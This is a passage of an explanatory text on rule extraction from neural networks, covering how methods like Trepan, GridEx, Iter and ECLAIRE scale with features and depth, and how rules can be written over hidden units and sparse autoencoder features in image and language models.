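A rule-extraction method can take too long to run on a large problem, or produce too many rules to read. Craven treats these as separate problems, because a fast method can still produce an unreadable list. The number of features affects both. The size of the network matters much less, at least for methods that only query it.

Suppose a network with a single unit receives 20 independent yes-or-no features, weights them equally, and approves when at least 10 are true. One m-of-n rule describes this network completely, but conjunctive rules need a separate rule for every choice of 10 features out of 20, or 184,756 rules.

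### How the counts grow

With *n* binary features, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and 3ⁿ conjunctive rules, because a rule can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. If GridEx cuts every feature into *p* parts, its first round creates pⁿ cells before it discards the empty ones. Iter considers at most 2*n* strips for each box.

| Features | Inputs, or GridEx cells with two parts per feature (2ⁿ) | Conjunctive rules, or GridEx cells with three parts per feature (3ⁿ) | Strips around one Iter box (2*n*) |
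|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.49 billion | 40 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100 |

Limiting the length of rules greatly reduces the number to search. With at most three literals per rule, 20 features allow 9,921 conjunctive rules and 50 features allow 161,801. For *n* features and a fixed limit *k*, the count grows roughly in proportion to nᵏ, which is polynomial in *n* but exponential in *k*.

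Aerial+, a recent method, relies on such a limit. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, to look for values that tend to occur together in a table. According to *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025), it marks every combination of values up to a maximum size, runs each through the network, and records which other values the network then assigns a high probability. *Discovering Association Rules in High-Dimensional Small Tabular Data* (2025) measured running times as the number of columns grew. Aerial+ scaled one to two orders of magnitude better than the other methods on wide tables, even counting training time, but training made it slower than conventional methods on narrow ones. It still can't find a pattern with more conditions than the limit allows.

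### How the five methods limit the work

REAL needs only *n* checks for each rule, but a single check may involve exponentially many inputs, and the number of rules can grow exponentially too. For the 10-of-20 network, a complete list of conjunctive rules would take about 3.7 million checks.

In the thesis, Trepan uses at most 31 tests per tree and 10,000 inputs per node. A tree with 31 tests has 63 nodes, so Trepan makes at most 630,000 queries, however many features there are. The promoter problem, with its 57 DNA positions, has about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs, so Trepan queries the network on only a tiny fraction of them.

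More features still make it slower to choose a test. Let *N* be the number of examples at a node, *n* the number of features, and *v* the largest number of values that any discrete feature has (2 if all the features are continuous). Craven multiplies three quantities:

- the cost of evaluating one m-of-n test on all the examples, which is at most proportional to *Nnv*, because a test can have up to *nv* literals
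- the number of changes to consider at each step of the search, which is at most proportional to *Nn*
- the number of steps, which is at most proportional to *nv*

The cost of expanding one node is therefore

$$O(N^2 n^3 v^2)$$

where *O* means that the cost grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. Doubling the number of features can make a node eight times as expensive. Without m-of-n tests, the cost falls to *O*(*dN*²*n*), where *d* is the node's depth in the tree, so doubling the features only doubles it. The price is usually lower fidelity for the same number of nodes.

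CART has less to do, because it tests one feature at a time and generates no inputs. For a continuous feature, a standard implementation sorts the examples and then moves the cut past one example at a time, updating the score as it goes. Sorting dominates, so a node costs

$$O(nN \log N)$$

If the splits are fairly even, the tree has about log *N* levels, and building the whole tree takes *O*(*nN* log² *N*) time. With 50 continuous features and 10,000 examples, the formula for one CART node gives about 7 million steps, while Trepan's worst case gives 5 × 10¹³. The comparison is rough because both formulas leave out constants and Trepan's search normally stops long before a test contains every possible literal.

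Limiting the size of a tree also limits how many features it can use. A tree with 31 single-feature tests can use at most 31 features, so it leaves out at least 26 of the 57 promoter positions. If the network gives weight to most of the 57, as Craven's did, the tree will lose fidelity however well CART chooses its tests.

GridEx benefits from discarding empty cells, since *N* examples can occupy at most *N* cells. The wine-quality data have 11 features, and cutting each into three would create 177,147 cells, but there are only about 5,200 training examples. A program can avoid creating the empty cells by working out which cell each example falls in. Even so, 5,200 rules would be too many to read, and Sabbatini and colleagues warn that the number of occupied cells may grow exponentially when the data are spread evenly. They therefore used adaptive cutting, which cut only the most important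 wine features into three and left the least important whole. GridEx then needed 12 rules, but those rules left out any effect of the uncut features.

Iter never creates a grid, but it fills a space with many features slowly. A box that spans half the range of every feature covers a quarter of the input space when there are two features, and less than 0.05% when there are 11. The same experiments show how much of the space each method's boxes filled, and how many test examples fell outside them:

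| Data set | Features | Space filled by Iter | Space filled by GridEx | Test examples Iter missed | Test examples GridEx missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Power plant | 4 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Aerofoil noise | 5 | 97.9% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Energy efficiency | 8 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Gas turbine emissions | 10 | 76.6% | 84.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
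| Wine quality | 11 | 62.3% | 13.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

Iter's coverage mostly falls as the number of features rises, although the data sets differ in other ways too. Coverage also depends on Iter's settings. In a later experiment on the power plant data, Sabbatini and Calegari found that Iter's boxes contained 58% of test examples with thin strips, one starting box and 100 rounds, and 93% with thicker strips, two starting boxes and 150 rounds.

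Assigning uncovered inputs to the nearest box can also take a lot of computation, because a box with *n* features has 2ⁿ corners and *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges. Sabbatini and Calegari advise against measuring distances to three points per edge when there are more than six features, since seven features already give 576 different points per box. But a program can find the nearest point of a box in *n* steps instead of 2ⁿ. It takes each feature separately, keeping the input's value if it lies within the box's interval and otherwise moving it to the nearer end.

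### When the size of the network matters

For a pedagogical method, a larger network makes each query slower, but the number of queries depends on the features, the settings and how complicated the network's behaviour is. In the telephone-fault experiment, Craven applied Trepan to groups of networks with more than 10,000 adjustable weights per group on average. One query to a simple network takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so 630,000 queries to a model of that size would take about 6 billion multiplications, which a modern laptop can do in a few seconds. Larger trees hardly improved fidelity in that experiment, so computing time wasn't what limited it.

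Large language models make each query much slower, but the number of queries is still the main obstacle. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) looks for rules about how a model's answer depends on the sources it receives. With 10 sources, there are 1,024 ways to include or leave out each one. If every query takes less than a second, the method can find all the rules in a few minutes. With 20 sources, trying every combination at half a second each would take six days. The paper suggests dividing the sources into batches or grouping several sources together. Batching can miss rules that involve sources from different batches, and grouping makes the rules less specific.

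The difficulty of proving that a rule holds for every input also depends on how many units the network has. Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly find any exception to the rule. Wurm uses this fact to show that exceptions are easy to verify. Finding one may be much harder, since 100 hidden units have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on-off patterns. Good provers rule out many patterns at once, but the worst cases remain hard.

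Another problem with decompositional methods that describe each unit separately is that their rule lists tend to grow with the network. Craven points out that this happens even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. Suppose a lender replaces the credit network with 100 nearly identical copies and follows their majority vote. The decisions hardly change, so a pedagogical method can still describe them with about four approval rules. A method that works unit by unit would write about 400 rules, plus a rule for combining the votes. It couldn't delete duplicates, because the copies would differ slightly.

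Reading the weights can make the search for rules faster. In the credit network, being employed can only help an applicant, so a search for approval rules never needs the literal "not employed". Excluding one literal per feature in this way reduces the candidate rules for a single unit from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. Craven also describes a method by Alexander and Mozer that finds the best m-of-n rule for a unit by comparing a number of templates proportional to *n*². The method is fast because it assumes that features are discrete and that units are either fully on or fully off, which is often untrue of trained networks. Craven observed that the extraction methods that worked on the widest range of networks tended to scale worst.

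The number of rules can also grow with the depth of the network. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) explains why two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, take exponential time. Both start with rules about the last hidden layer and rewrite every condition in terms of the layer below. If a rule has four conditions and each takes five rules to express, combining them produces 5⁴ = 625 rules. This can happen again at the next layer.

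Their own method, ECLAIRE, learns rules that predict from the original features when all four conditions hold together. The numbers of rules then add up instead of multiplying. With C5.0 as the rule learner, the running time is

$$O(LN^3u)$$

where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *N* the number of examples and *u* the largest number of units in any layer. Adding layers therefore increases the time only in proportion, but ten times as many examples can take a thousand times as long. ECLAIRE combines rules from every hidden layer and predicts by majority vote, so a reader can't treat one matching rule as the full reason for a decision.

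Deep networks are still difficult for some newer methods. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tests a tool that uses a network's internals to describe regions of the input space with inequalities. On images of handwritten digits, the tool's running time rose more steeply with the number of layers than that of VeriX, an existing tool that produces a different type of explanation. In a separate test on images of up to 50 × 50 pixels, the researchers used only two hidden layers of 50 units, partly to reduce the number of runs that timed out.

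### What makes a rule list long

For methods that only query the network, the length of an accurate rule list depends on the shape of the boundary between the network's answers. Even a network with billions of weights needs only one approval rule if it approves everyone with an income of at least 60. If the required income varies smoothly with every other feature, boxes fit the boundary badly. Suppose GridEx cuts each of *n* features into *p* parts. The boundary then passes through at least one cell for every combination of the other features' parts, which makes at least pⁿ⁻¹ cells. With ten parts per feature, that is 100 cells for three features and 100,000 for six. Each of these cells contains both approvals and refusals, so any single answer for the cell is wrong for some inputs.

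In their unified model of box-based methods, Sabbatini and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can't always cover the whole space, use few boxes and keep errors small all at once, especially with many features. The user has to decide which of these matters most.

Computers can process much longer lists of rules than people can. *IDSForge* (2026) describes a system that detects intrusions into computer networks using thousands of overlapping box-shaped rules for normal traffic. Checking every rule was too slow for live traffic, so the system removes unnecessary rules and groups the remaining boxes inside larger ones. It can skip a whole group if the traffic lies outside the larger box. When traffic matches no rule, the system raises an alert and shows the nearest rule as an explanation. That rule may be enough to explain the alert, but few people could read the whole list to learn how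 the system behaves in general.

### Why there are few comparable running times

Sabbatini and colleagues report how many rounds Iter took but not how long it ran, and Craven's formulas describe growth rather than actual times. Running the methods side by side would settle many of these questions, but only 27 of the 132 methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed had runnable software. For 17 of those, the software was code for particular experiments, which can be difficult to use on other data. The reviewers counted a method as having no software if its paper didn't clearly mention any, or if the website or code repository was no longer accessible.

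The lack of software affects published comparisons too. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues could not find an up-to-date version of DeepRED, so they compared ECLAIRE with a variant that used C5.0 instead of C4.5. They ran their experiments on a 2016 laptop and stopped any that took longer than six hours. The variant performs better than the original, so the substitution probably didn't favour ECLAIRE, but the results don't show how long the original would have taken.

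## What can such rules say about networks that read images or text?

All five methods assume that each input feature means something by itself, which is usually true of tabular data. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, trained a network to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements and used CART to extract 14 rules. They then tested which rules mattered for accuracy, and a version with only four rules classified 92% of cases correctly, compared with 94% for the network. A doctor can compare a rule about mean radius with what they already know about tumours. If the network's inputs were scans instead, the rules would contain conditions such as "pixel 312 is above 0.4". These rules might agree with the network just as often, but a doctor couldn't check them against medical knowledge.

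### Why a single pixel means so little

Suppose the lender's network reads a scan of the application form, and pixel 312 lies inside the box that employed applicants tick. If every form sits in the same place on the scanner, "pixel 312 is dark" means "employed", and a rule can use that pixel as it would use an employment column in a table. But if the forms shift by a few millimetres, the same pixel sometimes falls on the edge of the box and sometimes on blank paper. The network may still recognise the tick from the pattern of dark pixels, but no single pixel reliably indicates employment.

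Ciatto and colleagues distinguish *local* from *distributed* representations. In a local representation, each number describes an identifiable concept, such as income. In a distributed one, a number means almost nothing without the numbers around it. The perfectly aligned forms are a local representation of employment, and the shifted ones are a distributed representation.

Text has the same problem. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and nobody decides what each one should mean. The lender could instead give each word in the dictionary its own yes-or-no column. "Contains the word 'sad'" is a readable condition, and REAL could use it. But "not sad, just tired" and "not tired, just sad" contain the same words, so any surrogate that uses only these columns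 must give both the same answer, while a network that processes the words in order can give different answers.

Generating queries is harder too. Trepan draws each feature's value separately, so its artificial images would look like TV static. The network would classify them, but the results would reveal little about how it classifies photographs.

Few extraction methods are designed for images or text. The 132 methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed include at least six for images, one for text and one for graphs, which are sets of items joined by links. All eight date from 2020 or later. They are also all decompositional, probably because a method that uses only a network's inputs and outputs can produce rules only about pixels or tokens.

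### Writing rules about something else

The main way out is to write the rules over quantities that the network computes between its input and its output. If $z_j(x)$ is the activation of hidden unit *j* for input *x*, then

$$p_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_j(x) \ge t_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

can serve as a literal in the same way as "income is at least 60". ECLAIRE and other decompositional methods also use hidden units, but they translate every condition back into the original features, which is no help when those features are pixels.

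The new literals need a meaning, and it can come from different places:

| Rules written over | Example of a literal | Where the meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts chosen by people | The animal has stripes | People label examples in advance |
| Hidden units or filters | Filter 17 is active | Someone names each unit afterwards |
| Sparse features | The feature for sports statistics is active | Someone names each feature afterwards |

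Concepts that people choose in advance are the easiest to read. A researcher labels some images as striped or not striped, trains a small classifier to detect stripes from the network's activations, and repeats this for other concepts. Any of the five methods that accepts yes-or-no features can then produce rules from the classifiers' outputs. But the rules can include only concepts the researcher thought of. If the network recognises zebras partly by the dry grass behind them, and "dry grass" is not on the list, the rules will include stripes but not the grass. They may still match the network's output on almost every photograph, because most photographs of zebras show both.

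Filters avoid the need to choose concepts first. A *convolutional network* applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in an image, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A filter that detects ticks would therefore respond even if the form had shifted. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how a method called NeSyFOLD turns filters into rules:

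1. Run all the training images through the network and record the maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. Reduce each map to one number that measures its overall strength.
3. Calculate a threshold for each filter from the mean and standard deviation of these numbers. Record 1 if the filter reaches its threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Give the resulting table of ones and zeros to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions, such as "bedroom if filter 3 is active, unless filter 8 is active too".
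5. Name each filter after the labelled concept that best matches the area where it is active.

Step 2 discards the pattern's position. On the application form, a filter for ticks would show that the applicant had ticked a box, but not whether that box was "employed" or "owns a home", unless the filter also responded to the words beside it. Step 3 chooses thresholds without using the network's outputs, so a threshold can fall in the wrong place, as it can with equal income bins.

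The match in step 5 is the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a filter is active on 60 squares of an image, a bed covers 80 and they share 40, the match is 40/100 = 0.4. The method names the filter after the concept with the highest match. Unless it also requires a minimum match, it will give the wrong name to a filter that detects something nobody labelled.

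Vision transformers are harder to describe this way because they divide an image into patches, combine information from all of them, and have no filters that act as separate concept detectors. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adds a layer of units that learn to be either on or off, each responding to a visual concept, and then extracts rules over those units. If the new layer becomes part of the classifier, the rules explain the modified network rather than the original, just as rules from a network trained on binned incomes explain only that network.

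### From activations to rules about tweets

*NEUROLOGIC* applies the idea to a language model. Its researchers used DistilBERT, a model with six layers and about 66 million weights, which someone had already trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. For each neuron and each emotion, find the threshold that best separates tweets with that emotion from the rest.
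2. Keep the 15 neurons that separate each emotion best. Each one becomes a yes-or-no condition.
3. List every pattern of answers that occurs among the tweets with that emotion. Write each pattern as a conjunctive rule with 15 literals.
4. Use a decision-tree learner to replace this list with fewer and shorter rules.
5. Find out which words the rules depend on by hiding words and checking whether a rule stops applying.

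The score in step 1, called purity, is the share of tweets with the emotion that push the neuron to the threshold or above, plus the share of other tweets that leave it below. If 85 of 100 sad tweets push a neuron to 0.7 or more, and 270 of 300 other tweets leave it below 0.7, its purity is 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75. A neuron that has nothing to do with sadness scores about 1, and one that separates sad tweets from the rest perfectly scores 2.

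Step 3 produces the same kind of rule that REAL starts from, with one literal for every feature. If the sad tweets produced only the patterns (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) on neurons A, B and C, the list would contain three rules. The tree learner might reduce these to two, "A and B" and "A and C". The learner also has to generalise, because 15 yes-or-no conditions allow 32,768 patterns, many of which will never occur in the data.

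This method also needs binary features for its later steps, so step 1 binarises each neuron's activation, which is continuous. A single threshold per neuron and emotion can't pick out sad tweets when the neuron takes middling values for them and high or low values for all others. A method that accepts continuous features could use the activations directly. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that learns decision trees over a network's neurons, can test either whether a neuron is on or its numerical value. GridEx would also accept numerical values, but a layer has hundreds of neurons, and halving the range of each would create far too many cells.

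These are the results for each layer of DistilBERT:

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Rules for all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.70% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.84% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

The model was 80.59% accurate and the rules 80.58%. The whole collection has only about 5,000 tweets, so that gap is less than one tweet, and the two presumably got the same number right. But if they got different tweets wrong, they could agree on as few as 61% of tweets, and the paper doesn't give the fidelity for this experiment.

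The rules from the last layer also describe only a small part of the computation. Most of the processing that turns words into an emotion is complete by layer 6, and only the final classification step remains, so it isn't surprising that a few thresholds can reproduce that step. Layer 1 is much closer to the words, and its rules are only about half as accurate even though there are twice as many.

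The researchers looked at the highest-scoring rule for sadness in each layer of the network. In layers 1 and 2, this rule depended mostly on common words such as "the", "i" and "at", combined with their position in the sentence. "Sad" became prominent in layer 4. In layer 6, nearly everything the rule depended on was a word for sadness or distress, such as "depression", "lost", "nightmare" or "anxiety".

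For the class "sadness", these words and their positions had an F1 score of 0.499. EmoLex, a dictionary that marks a tweet as sad if it contains any word from a list, scored 0.297. The extracted words are a better guide than the dictionary, but still a poor one. F1 for one emotion and accuracy over all four aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that the rules lose much of their accuracy when they are translated from neurons, which nobody can observe by reading a tweet, into words.

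The same paper does report fidelity for tables. It compares the method with ECLAIRE on networks that classify breast cancers and telescope signals:

| Problem | Input features | NEUROLOGIC: fidelity | NEUROLOGIC: rules | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone receptor status | 1,000 | 92.7% | 5.8 | 94.7% | 48.3 |
| Tumour type | 1,004 | 92.0% | 3.6 | 89.4% | 30.0 |
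| Gamma rays | 10 | 90.8% | 6.0 | 87.4% | 392.2 |

NEUROLOGIC achieves similar fidelity with far fewer rules. But if its rules refer to hidden neurons, a reader also needs the decision trees that translate each neuron into the original features, so the full explanation may not be as short as the rule lists suggest.

### Rules over sparse features

Single neurons are awkward units to build rules from because one neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that language models more plausibly represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons. Suppose "loan" raises the activation of neuron 1, "river" raises that of neuron 2, and "bank" raises both. A rule that only applies a threshold to neuron 1 would then fail to distinguish "loan" from "bank".

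A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate such patterns. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. For a vector *h* of activations,

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

where *z* is the longer list, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of *h*, *f* and *g* are fixed functions, and training sets the other quantities. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises large or numerous non-zero entries in *z*. If both neurons in the example are high, the autoencoder can describe this with two active entries, "loan" and "river", or with the single entry "bank". The penalty favours the single entry.

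Researchers call the entries of *z* features, but "sparse feature" is a safer name because the autoencoder finds them inside the model, unlike income or employment. *Position* (2025), a paper about the uses of sparse autoencoders, counts a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Such a feature is again a local representation, and it is nearly binary.

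Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules over sparse features in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied its *attention heads*, the parts that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each rule describes when one sparse feature in a head's output becomes active, and there are three types:

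- A skip-gram rule requires one token followed later by another. One feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If".
- An absence rule prevents activation. Another feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppresses it.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

To find skip-gram rules, the researchers took up to 100 sparse features that could raise the output feature. For each of these, they took the 100 features that would attract the most attention to it. They ranked the resulting pairs, up to 10,000 in all, and joined the best ones with "or". About 100 such rules described most output features well. Later layers needed more rules, and these fitted less well.

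Here, too, the method simplifies numbers to yes or no, so a rule predicts only whether a feature is active. The test was easy because, for each feature, the researchers used the 100 pieces of text that activated it most strongly and 100 that didn't activate it at all. Weak activations, which are presumably the hardest to predict, were rare or missing. Counting rules also show what information is lost when numbers are reduced to yes or no.

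The number of rules is a bigger obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the experiment sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, describing this sample alone would take 1.44 million rules. These rules would still leave out the layers between the attention heads and how features combine to produce the next word. Someone could use a few of them to study one behaviour, but nobody could read them all as a surrogate for the model.

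### Does the explanation depend too much on the concepts?

An extracted rule may disagree with the network, as any surrogate can, but its literals may also not mean what their names suggest. Suppose a rule labels a tweet as sad whenever a certain neuron is active, and its fidelity measured on the neurons is 100%. If the neuron is named "words of grief" but also responds to sarcasm, a person who applies the rule by hand will wrongly predict the network's label for sarcastic tweets.

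Sparse features add another possible error, because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a way to test for this error. The researchers keep only the largest entries of *z*, rebuild the activations from them, put the result back into the language model and run the remaining layers. If the output changes a lot, the sparse features have missed something that the model uses. If it hardly changes, the features contain most of what matters, but the names given to them could still be wrong.

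Defenders of these methods reply that researchers can test for such errors by *intervention*, changing one thing and observing the effect. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires that an explanation of a vision model be readable, open to controlled experiments and precise enough to let people change the model's behaviour. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can add a feature's pattern to the activations or subtract it, then run the rest of the model. Under a rule that the feature for sports statistics leads to the label "sport", subtracting the feature should make that label less likely.

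Friedman and colleagues changed the text instead. They took examples that fitted a skip-gram rule and inserted one to four copies of a word that should suppress the feature. The feature's activation fell further with each copy. This supports the absence rules, which people might easily miss if they looked only at examples where a feature is active. In ordinary text, only 5% to 25% of the examples that fitted a skip-gram rule also contained a suppressing feature.

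Interventions can mislead too. NEUROLOGIC hides one word at a time, so if a tweet contains both "sad" and "depressed" and either is enough to activate a neuron, hiding one of them leaves the neuron active. The results would then suggest that the neuron depends on neither word. Changing activations directly can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce, much like giving the credit network an applicant who both owns and rents.

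Intervening on a feature also does not show that its name is right. Subtracting a feature named "words of grief" may make "sadness" less likely even if the feature also responds to sarcasm. Testing the name requires predicting which new inputs will activate the feature and then checking. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that makes this easier for text classifiers. The tool shows pieces of text that activate a feature, the model's mistakes on them, and how the predicted probabilities vary with the feature's activation. Users can also type in their own text to see whether the feature responds.

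These tests work for one feature or rule at a time, so they are far from explaining a large model completely. Inspecting features by hand is also slow. Language models can help describe features, but Friedman and colleagues warn that the descriptions are subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate, with or without this help.
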